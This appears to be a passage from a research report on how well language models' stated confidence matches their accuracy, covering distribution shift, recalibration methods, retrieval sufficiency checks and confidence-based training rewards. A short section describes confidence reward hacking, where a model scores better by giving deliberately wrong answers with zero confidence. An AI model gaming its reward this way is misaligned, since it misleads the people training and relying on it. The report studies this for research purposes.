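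The rates of harmful errors depend on one radiologist's judgement. A second radiologist agreed with the high-risk labels for only 60% of the options. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable, because every condition uses the same labels.

### Stated confidence and following a distractor

A wrong statement is harder to recognise when it concerns an obscure fact. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked eight model versions 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones. In the main test, the prompt included the model's earlier answer, followed by a different, wrong answer attributed to a source. The model reasoned in writing, rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and gave a final answer.

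On obscure questions, models were more likely to follow the distractor when their stated confidence was low. The odds of following it fell by about 38% with each additional point of confidence. Average confidence was 2.98 when models followed the distractor and 4.42 when they kept the right answer. Stated confidence was therefore a useful warning here, even though the models usually had little knowledge to check the claim against.

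Among obscure questions, however, confidence correlated only weakly (0.134) with whether the model had known the answer beforehand. The confidence scale was also coarse, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose 5 in 91% of its replies. The analysis left out replies that gave neither the right answer nor the distractor, which made up 22% to 51% of replies to obscure questions, depending on the model.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to be an exception, with almost no correlation between its confidence and following the distractor across all prompts. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to a prompt that told models to rely on their own knowledge, under which Claude often followed the document with high confidence. But on obscure questions, the correlation across that prompt and the main one was −0.59, so Claude tended to follow the distractor when its confidence was low.

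A third prompt, which told models to answer only from the document, is a more likely cause. Nearly all of them did so, and their confidence was then about the document. Including this prompt and the famous questions also weakened GPT-4o's correlation from −0.73 to −0.23.

Individual replies could still be misleading. A document described Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, as a politician. Claude accepted this under one prompt and rejected it under another. Both times, it listed the same facts about Seki in its reasoning and gave a confidence of 4.

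### Irrelevant text that shortens reasoning

Text that suggests no answer can also change a model's confidence. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before 400 olympiad mathematics problems. All five reasoning models they tested wrote less and solved fewer problems.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with the plays | Reasoning tokens, without → with |
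|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.5% → 67.8% | 28,771 → 16,415 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.8% → 64.0% | 24,180 → 11,876 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% → 67.0% | 9,240 → 6,252 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% → 70.8% | 29,615 → 23,380 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% → 80.3% | 23,090 → 19,879 |

Other tests added an earlier unrelated question or a second problem. Across all the tests, reasoning became up to 74% shorter. Most of the reduction came after the model had found an answer. In Qwen3 32B, the reasoning before the first candidate answer shrank by 12% and the reasoning after it by 36%.

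To test whether the padding itself suppressed checking, the researchers cut the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and let the model continue. Within the next 64 tokens, it ended its reasoning 21% of the time with no padding and 46% with 16,000 tokens of padding. The word "wait", which often introduces a check, appeared in 11% of continuations without padding and 5% with it.

Padding also raised stated confidence. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Qwen3 32B had written without padding, again removed the end, and asked the model to rate its confidence in the partial solution. It chose the highest category, "almost certain", in 62% of cases without padding and 90% with 16,000 tokens of padding. The reasoning was identical and the plays contained nothing about the problem, so the model had no reason to be more confident. When it gave a number from 0 to 99 instead, the share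 of top scores rose only from 86% to 90%, so the size of the effect depends on the rating scale.

The models identified the plays as irrelevant, but this didn't restore the missing checks. Qwen3 32B's reasoning, for example, occasionally mentioned the plays, dismissed them and returned to the mathematics. Rodionov and colleagues did not measure agreement between answers, so their results don't show whether padding made wrong answers differ from one another.

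Asking for maximum effort lengthened GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, but it was still about half as long with the plays in the prompt as without them. Adding an instruction at the end of the reasoning to check everything again raised Gemma's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays left in the prompt. When the plays were removed before the check, its accuracy reached 71.8%, close to the 72.7% it achieved without padding. Qwen3.5 27B recovered less, reaching 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them, compared with its original 74.5%.

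## Calibration under distribution shift

People often check a model's confidence on one set of questions and rely on it for another. Researchers call a difference between the two sets a distribution shift. For example, padding a prompt with Shakespeare's plays made one model more confident in reasoning it had written without them, and a calibration check on unpadded problems would not have detected this. The tenant also faces a distribution shift if the only available check used complete leases.

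### One average over two groups

Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.8 for every answer. Half of its questions come from a group on which it is always right, and half from a group on which it is right 60% of the time. Its accuracy on the mix is 80%, so its confidence is calibrated. On the second group alone, the same confidence is 20 points too high, although the model hasn't changed. If a share w of the questions comes from the first group, then

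accuracy = w × 1.0 + (1 − w) × 0.6,

which equals 0.8 only when w is 0.5. A model that could tell the groups apart, and reported 1.0 for one and 0.6 for the other, would stay calibrated for every w.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, found a real case of this in Laya, the model from the earlier test on truncated documents. Laya chooses from a list of options and writes no text. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,065 items, such as support tickets to sort into categories, was 0.073, which looks acceptable. But it averaged 95% confidence and 72% accuracy on questions with 12 options, and 63% confidence and 69% accuracy on those with three to five. This overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancelled out in the overall ECE. Khan and Misri also computed the ECE separately for each of four question types, and the average was 0.143.

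The hidden difference affects how well a threshold works. A single threshold meant to keep errors at 10% accepted only 6.9% of the answers, and 13.0% of those were wrong. A separate threshold for each question type accepted 45.4%, with 10.3% wrong. A language model wrote and labelled all the items, so these figures may not hold for real support tickets.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Let x be what the model receives and y the right answer. In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but P(y | x), the probability of each answer for a given input, stays the same. For example, a clinic might start to see older patients, while the probability of a condition given a patient's age and symptoms stays the same. In label shift, the mix of right answers changes but P(x | y) stays the same. The condition might become more common while the people who have it show the same symptoms as before.

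If a model's confidence on each input equals the probability that its answer is correct, it stays calibrated under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but those probabilities do not. A model that is calibrated only on average can lose its calibration when the mix changes. For example, a model that always reports 0.8 is calibrated only on mixes of inputs where 80% of its answers are correct.

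Label shift has a simple correction if the old and new base rates are known. Let p be the model's probability that a patient has the condition, and π the share of patients who have it. Then

ln(p_new / (1 − p_new)) = ln(p_old / (1 − p_old)) + ln(π_new / (1 − π_new)) − ln(π_old / (1 − π_old)).

Suppose a model is calibrated at a specialist clinic where half the patients have the condition, and it gives one patient a probability of 0.8. A general practice where 20% of patients have the condition now uses the same model. For a patient with the same symptoms, correcting for the lower prevalence reduces the log-odds from 1.39 to 0, so the corrected probability is 0.5. The correction changes every patient's log-odds by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. It gives the wrong answer if the general practice also sees milder cases, because the symptoms that go with the condition are then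 different too.

### A prompt that loses its context

Suppose the tenant's software supplies the whole lease in 95% of cases and cuts it off in the other 5%. The model gives ten matching answers every time. It is right about 99% of the complete leases and 60% of the truncated ones, so its overall accuracy is

0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.97.

Someone who tests the system on this mix will find that 97% of unanimous answers are right, but for tenants with truncated leases the figure is only 60%. If an update makes the software truncate every lease, overall accuracy falls to that level while agreement stays at 1.0.

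Truncation counts as covariate shift only if the visible text shows that something was cut. A lease that stops mid-sentence is a recognisable kind of input with its own warranted confidence, and an update that produces more such leases changes only the mix of inputs. But if the cut falls after a complete clause, the same text could be a short lease with nothing missing. Suppose the law sets a notice period of 30 days for leases that don't mention one. "30 days" is then right for the short lease but often wrong for the truncated one, because the missing text may state a different period. P(y | x) therefore differs between the two populations, and no score computed from the visible text alone can be calibrated for both.

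The version of Laya trained on long documents had few training texts that lacked the decisive passage, and its confidence barely fell when that passage was missing.

### Corrections fitted on other questions

Recalibration uses questions with known answers to learn a correction, which it then applies to new ones. The most common method, temperature scaling, searches for the temperature τ that minimises

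−(1/n) × Σ ln p_i(τ),

where p_i(τ) is the probability of the right answer to question i at temperature τ. It has one adjustable number and never changes which answer is most probable. Other methods work on the confidence alone. Histogram binning, for example, replaces each confidence with the accuracy measured among answers in the same bin.

*Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) for the finding that calibration corrections made after training perform poorly under distribution shift. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the predictions were poorly calibrated there.

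Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, measured how much calibration depends on the data used to fit the temperature. They tested four open post-trained models on multiple-choice questions from school science, medicine and other subjects, with the temperature fitted either on questions of the same kind or on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The table gives the ECE.

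| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

Each model's accuracy is the same in all three columns, so difficulty can't explain the differences. Using the temperature from Alpaca was worse than using no correction for two of the four models.

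Jin and colleagues propose changing the model itself, with a training method that rewards spread-out predictions on one set of questions while requiring the model to keep fitting the right answers on another. After this training on Alpaca, every model except OLMo had a lower ECE on the multiple-choice questions than it did with the transferred temperature, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. In a second test, they trained the models on one set of factual questions, tested them on another and used agreement as the measure of confidence. Average calibration error was 0.085 without the method, 0.067 with it, and 0.111 with a rival training method, even after tuning.

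A shift can also change only how the questions are written. Khan and Misri altered the text of four item sets in six ways, including adding typos, converting it to upper case and removing the second half. They then applied a histogram correction fitted on the clean text. The table shows the ECE, averaged over question types, for upper case, the most damaging change. The second row is for a version of Laya trained further on similar items.

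| Version of Laya | Clean text | Upper case | Upper case, correction from clean text | Upper case, correction from upper case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.169 | 0.116 |
| Trained further | 0.056 | 0.202 | 0.160 | 0.091 |

For the released version of Laya, a correction fitted on clean text reduced the error by 0.091, which is 63% of the 0.144 reduction from a correction fitted on upper-case text. For the version trained further, the figure was only 38%. Upper case removes almost no information, yet the released version's accuracy fell from 68% to 50%. Laya is a small model, and large chat models may be less affected by capitals.

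### Learning a correction from agreement

A tenant's software company may have thousands of leases but no list of right answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* presents BASC, a method that fits a correction to confidence scores without such a list. It draws two answers to each question, records only whether they match, and learns how often they match at each confidence score. One pair is weak evidence about a single question, but over many questions the average match rate at a given score equals the average agreement at that score. Once the correction is fitted, a new question needs only one answer.

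The gap between corrected confidence and accuracy has a limit:

|accuracy − confidence| ≤ |agreement − confidence| + |accuracy − agreement|,

with each quantity averaged over answers that have the same confidence. A theorem guarantees that the first term on the right shrinks as the number of questions grows, provided that the new questions come from the same source. It says nothing about the second term, which is large when a model repeats its errors.

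The researchers tested BASC on reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters. They fitted the correction on one question set and applied it either to new questions from that set or to a different set of the same broad type. The question-answering sets were SciQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. The table gives the average ECE. The learned score in the third row comes from the model's internal activity.

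| Confidence measure | Mathematics, same set | Mathematics, other set | Question answering, same set | Question answering, other set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, uncorrected | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Token probability with BASC | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned score with BASC | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement with 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

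Changing the set tripled the error of corrected token probability on mathematics, making it worse than uncorrected token probability. The learned score was less affected. It also did well when fitted on some languages and tested on others, with an ECE of 0.076 compared with 0.135 for uncorrected token probability.

Agreement overstated or understated accuracy by an average of 14 points on question answering, compared with four on mathematics, so someone who checked it only on mathematics would have underestimated its error on factual questions. It looks stable across each pair of columns because it doesn't depend on a fitted correction.

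### Harder questions or different questions

New questions are often both different and harder, so it can be difficult to tell which change caused poor calibration. Harder questions don't necessarily worsen calibration, as long as the model's confidence falls with its accuracy. A researcher can isolate the effect of shift by keeping the test questions fixed and changing only the training questions.

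Results from Xie and colleagues allow this comparison. They trained Llama 3 8B on school science questions and found that its ECE was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Their method, early uncertainty anchoring, saves a copy of the model at the early stage and trains with

loss = usual loss + α × KL(early ‖ current) + β × KL(prototype ‖ current).

The first penalty grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the early copy. The second does the same for probabilities based on how close each question is, in the early copy's internal activity, to the typical question for each answer. The table shows the ECE on two test sets for ordinary and anchored training, with the model trained either on the same set or on ARC-Easy, a set of easier science questions.

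| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary training | Ordinary, same set | Ordinary, ARC-Easy | Anchored, same set | Anchored, ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 80–81% | 0.172 | 0.183 | 0.036 | 0.093 |
| SciQ | 92–93% | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.022 | 0.025 |

When a model trained on ARC-Easy in the ordinary way was tested on ARC-Challenge, its ECE rose from 0.065 to 0.183. Most of the increase came from harder questions, since a model trained on ARC-Challenge itself did almost as badly. The ECE barely changed on SciQ, which was also new to the model trained on ARC-Easy but no harder. Shift mattered more for the anchored model on ARC-Challenge, because that model was well calibrated without the shift. Even so, its ECE after the shift was half that of ordinary training.

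Most studies vary the test set instead, which mixes the two effects. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained two reasoning models on mathematics problems and tested them on other subjects. The models state a confidence twice. Before reasoning, the target is the share of all sampled answers to the question that are right. After the answer, the target is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each stated confidence p earns a reward of

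1 − (p − target)²,

on top of the usual reward for a correct answer. The table compares CALIBER's second confidence with that of models rewarded for correct answers alone.

| Test set | CALIBER accuracy, 7B / 30B | ECE, correctness reward, 7B / 30B | ECE, CALIBER, 7B / 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits (as in training) | 78% / 82% | 0.211 / 0.162 | 0.028 / 0.022 |
| GPQA Diamond | 38% / 58% | 0.609 / 0.400 | 0.093 / 0.025 |
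| TriviaQA | 63% / 57% | 0.317 / 0.418 | 0.082 / 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 5% / 5% | 0.789 / 0.942 | 0.296 / 0.399 |

CALIBER kept its advantage on every set. The mathematics figures are slightly optimistic, because Finlay and colleagues used the same 1,000 problems to choose which training stage to report. On SimpleQA, CALIBER was still far too confident. The 7B model's Brier score there was 0.163, while a constant confidence of 0.05 would have scored about 0.048.

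A low ECE can arise by accident, as it did for another model in the same study, a 30B model that stated its confidence only before reasoning. On mathematics its ECE was 0.023, almost the same as CALIBER's, but its AUROC was 0.508, so its confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its ECE on the other three sets was 0.190, 0.183 and 0.756. A model with the same accuracy that always reported a confidence of 0.805 would have an ECE of 0.191, 0.184 and 0.756. The whole increase is therefore what one would expect from constant confidence on harder questions.

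Methods with similar calibration on familiar questions can also differ widely on unfamiliar ones. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets of the two confidences, the 7B model's ECE on mathematics was 0.024, slightly better than CALIBER's 0.028. On SimpleQA, the swapped version had an ECE of 0.529, compared with 0.296 for CALIBER. Someone choosing by ECE on mathematics would therefore have picked the version that was worse calibrated on SimpleQA, although CALIBER's AUROC on mathematics was slightly higher (0.806 against 0.790).

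### A guarantee that depends on the settings

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A researcher takes n questions with known answers and scores each one, for example as 1 minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. The threshold is the k-th smallest score, where k is 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. With 99 questions, it is the 90th smallest. For a new question, the list includes every answer whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.75, that means every answer with a probability of at least 0.25. The guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, because a poor model produces longer lists. It does require exchangeability, which means that the new question's score is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking.

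Changing the temperature can break exchangeability, just as changing the questions can. In the first lease example, the model gave the right answer, "60 days", a probability of 0.30 at temperature 1 and 0.20 at temperature 0.5. A list of answers with a probability cut-off of 0.25 therefore includes it only at temperature 1.

Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested conformal prediction on eight small models. They varied the temperature and the weights' numerical precision, which companies often reduce to save memory. They fitted thresholds under each of 12 settings, then applied them to the models running at temperature 0.5 and low precision, with a target coverage of 90%.

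| Question set | Same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia (topic labels) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, answer lists designed to miss the right answer 10% of the time missed it almost half the time in the worst case, even though the trained model and the kind of questions stayed the same. Using the largest threshold from any of the settings restored the target rate in nearly every case but made the lists longer.

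Even when the guarantee holds, it applies only on average across questions. If 5% of leases are truncated, the lists can contain the right notice period for 92% of complete leases but only 52% of truncated ones and still reach 90% overall.

### Leading models on very hard questions

The best-known test of confidence on hard questions is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions that the organisers screened against the leading models of the time. Scale Labs asks each model for its confidence and reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging, so large gaps count for more. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the results as of 1 May 2026. The last column adds accuracy and calibration error to give the constant confidence that would produce the same error.

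| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Equivalent constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 | 82% |
| Muse Spark | 41% | 50 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24% | 67 | 91% |
| GLM 4.5 | 8% | 79 | 87% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 5% | 77 | 82% |
| Nova Pro | 4% | 80 | 84% |

Accuracy varies more than tenfold between these models, but the equivalent confidence stays between 82% and 97%. The stronger models may therefore have lower calibration error mostly because they answer more questions correctly, while being only slightly better at recognising hard ones. GPT-5.4 Pro had lower calibration error than Gemini at similar accuracy, so accuracy doesn't explain all of the difference.

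Newer models are more accurate. On Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, Claude Fable 5 scores 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 scores 54.9%. A model with Fable's accuracy and an average confidence of 90% would still have a calibration error of at least 34 points.

The way the organisers chose the questions also inflates these errors. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 800 right, which is perfect calibration. If an examiner keeps only the 200 it got wrong, its confidence on them is still 0.8 but its accuracy is zero. The effect is smaller for newer models, which share only some of the mistakes of the models used for screening. Errors in the answer key add to the problem. *Humanity's Last Exam*, another version of the article, reports a 2025 estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and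 biology questions could be wrong. A high calibration error on this exam is therefore weak evidence about a model's confidence on ordinary questions.

Results on open research problems are similar, though these problems were not screened for wrong answers. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a leading model for the probability that it could settle each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. The average was 62%, and no estimate was below 50%, but the model solved only nine (10%). Its estimates still distinguished solved from unsolved problems better than chance (AUROC 0.714). It solved three of the eight problems it rated between 80% and 89%, and two of the 42 it rated below 60%, so the estimates were useful for choosing which problems to try first.

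The same model can also be overconfident on one task and well calibrated on another. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol answered questions from documents with a stated confidence of about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean documents, mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried in other text, and nearly six points underconfident on the portraits.

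Calibration can worsen when the type of question changes, even within one field. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.033 for GPT-5.4 and 0.022 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on multiple-choice questions about scientific mechanisms. When judging whether a future scientific advance was feasible, every model in the study was overconfident, with an ECE between 0.16 and 0.31.

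Models are overconfident on some questions they can't answer, but not all. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) includes questions whose answers nobody could know, and the best-calibrated of its 15 models were slightly underconfident on those. Most of the miscalibration came from severe overconfidence on spatial puzzles and questions that required looking up words. These questions give no obvious sign that the model is likely to fail, and neither does a lease that has been cut off at the end of a clause.

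## Methods that detect missing information or reward admitting it

If a lease is cut off at the end of a clause, a model may treat it as complete, but software can search the text for a notice period before the model answers. Developers can also train a model to report probabilities that match how often it is correct, or to decline to answer, and can adjust its confidence while it is in use. These methods measure different things and require different resources, and each leaves some errors undetected.

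### Checking whether the context is sufficient

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. A relevant passage can still lack the answer. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), Joren, Zhang and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

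This definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so software can apply it when nobody knows the answer. But false text can count as sufficient. For example, a page from another tenant's lease would pass the check because it contains a notice period. Telling the model to abstain doesn't solve this problem either. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that such instructions failed in small models when a passage contained a plausible wrong answer.

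Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rate automatically whether a context was sufficient to answer a question. Given instructions and one worked example, the model agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult question-context pairs. The table shows how five models answered the same 115 questions, 52 of which had insufficient context.

| Model | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
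|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

When the context was insufficient, the models still answered between 27% and 50% of the questions. For every model except GPT-4o, most of those answers were wrong.

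On standard question sets, leading models did much better, correctly answering 35% to 62% of the questions whose context the rater marked as insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to memory. Some right answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in other cases the model supplied one missing step or the rater was mistaken. The 115 questions were chosen to depend on their context, so they are a better guide to how models perform on private documents such as leases.

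Because models are often right without sufficient context, abstaining whenever the rater finds a gap would discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the rater's verdict with the model's own confidence:

P(answer is wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b₀ + b₁ × confidence + b₂ × sufficient,

where "sufficient" is 1 or 0 and the three weights come from questions with known answers. The system abstains when this probability is too high. For the same share of questions answered, the combination raised accuracy by 2% to 10% over confidence alone in many cases. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma on HotPotQA when it answered only the questions it was surest about. There was no gain for Gemma on MuSiQue, where it was right only 18.4% of the time overall.

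The method takes a lot of computation for small models. The rater had 24 billion parameters, and measuring an open model's confidence required 20 sampled answers plus repeated requests to judge them. The rater processed long contexts in chunks of 1,600 tokens and classified a context as sufficient if any single chunk was, so it can miss an answer whose parts are in different chunks.

### Cheaper checks and repeated searches

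An instruction to abstain is easy to add, but Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, found it unreliable. They told 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and some refused many questions with sufficient evidence, up to 29.7%.

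The proposed alternative, RINSE, reads only the question and the passages. It adds up three scores, which measure whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates the passages as sufficient when read together. This took 36.5 milliseconds per question. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same example, RINSE scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model prompted directly. The test only compares versions of the same example, so it doesn't show that a single cut-off would work for all questions.

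Chen and colleagues also show that tests of such checks can easily mislead. On one question set, counting the passages was enough to identify the sufficient version 89.1% of the time. On SQuAD, counting how many of the question's words appear in the passage separated answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time, but only 57.3% of the time when the unanswerable questions were about the passage. The truncated lease resembles the harder case, because its remaining pages still mention landlords, tenants and dates.

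A cautious check also rejects some sufficient contexts. The judge in *S2G-RAG* (2026) accepted 6.4% of insufficient contexts on HotPotQA but rejected 31.6% of sufficient ones. A yes-or-no verdict also works poorly when the context covers only part of a question, because the model should answer that part and abstain on the rest. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) studies such questions.

A check is more useful if it identifies what information is missing. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that does this and then searches again. In the paper's example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergies. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the system searches the records for "rashes" and "adverse events". The system answered 90.1% of 824 multi-step questions correctly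 when it had to choose among four document collections. Google reports accuracy gains of up to 34% over standard RAG, but the system also plans its searches and rewrites queries, so the sufficiency check accounts for only part of the gain. For the tenant, another search helps only if page six is still stored somewhere the software can reach.

### Completing the question in several ways

Sometimes the gap is in the question itself. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, look for such gaps by having a language model write several clarifications, each of which completes the question in a different way. The answering model then responds to each completed question several times. If completion k has weight w_k and produces the answer distribution p_k, then

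H(Σ w_k p_k) = [H(Σ w_k p_k) − Σ w_k H(p_k)] + Σ w_k H(p_k),

where H is entropy. The left side is the total uncertainty. The part in square brackets measures disagreement between completions, and the last term is the average uncertainty that remains within them.

In van Buuren's test, GPT-4o-mini was asked what AFC stands for without being shown the passage, and it gave the same answer in all ten samples. Suppose a second model completes the question with either "in Asian soccer" or "in the Super Bowl", with equal weight, and the answering model always says "Asian Football Confederation" to the first and "American Football Conference" to the second. The method then detects the ambiguity, as the first row of the table shows. The other rows show the results for different answers.

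| Answers to the two completed questions | Total entropy | Between completions | Within completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A; always B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half A and half B for both | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always A for both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same total but need different remedies. In the first, the user needs to say which AFC they mean. In the second, the completed questions are clear, but the model lacks the information to answer them.

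Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5, using ten answers per completed question. On 200 questions from AmbigQA, disagreement between completions detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.717 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications. Semantic entropy on the original question reached only 0.549, and asking the model whether the question was ambiguous reached 0.550. When people wrote the clarifications, the AUROC rose to 0.898, so the main weakness was that GPT-4 often failed to produce the right ones.

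Each added completion requires more computation. Five completions with ten answers each require 50 answers, plus the clarifications themselves. The method fails if every completion makes the same assumption. To apply it to the lease, a model would have to invent possible notice clauses. If every clause set a 30-day notice period, the answers would agree as before.

### Rewarding honest confidence

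Joren and colleagues found that a model can abstain less after training, even when the training data includes examples of abstention. They trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 MuSiQue questions and changed the answer to "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context. On new questions, abstention fell from 11.8% to 2.2% and wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. A version trained without the "I don't know" examples never abstained, so the examples had some effect, but too little to offset the rest of the training.

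A reward can instead depend on the confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence q, and pay

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, then

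expected reward = p − p × (1 − q)² − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only if q equals p, so honest reporting is optimal. An honest model scores p² on average, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

Suppose "30 days" is right in 60% of leases that look like the tenant's, and "60 days" in 30%. Answering "30 days" earns 0.36 on average with a stated confidence of 0.6, but only 0.20 with a confidence of 1.0. Answering "60 days" with a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09. The best policy is therefore to say "30 days" every time and report 0.6. Agreement among samples would still be 1.0, so this reward corrects the stated confidence but leaves agreement as misleading as before.

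Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest "30 days" earns −0.24, but a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. A logarithmic penalty has the same flaw even with the correctness reward, because an honest "30 days" then earns 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* and show that it can occur when models train on real question sets.

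Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotPotQA questions. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included only one and a third included neither. The table compares the trained model with one rewarded only for correctness, on HotPotQA and six other question sets. In the second row, a separate model estimates the confidence.

| Method | HotPotQA: accuracy | HotPotQA: ECE | HotPotQA: AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
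|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the error was less than half what it was with the correctness reward, but still 21 points. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

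The new reward mattered more than the instruction to reason about uncertainty. Adding that instruction to the model trained for correctness reduced its ECE on HotPotQA only slightly, from 0.37 to 0.34. The training requires many questions with known answers. To teach a model about truncated leases, a developer would need leases with pages removed, in roughly the proportions found in actual use.

### Penalties for wrong answers

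Rewards can also influence whether a model answers at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mainly grade this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer.

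With a probability c of being right, answering earns on average

c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t).

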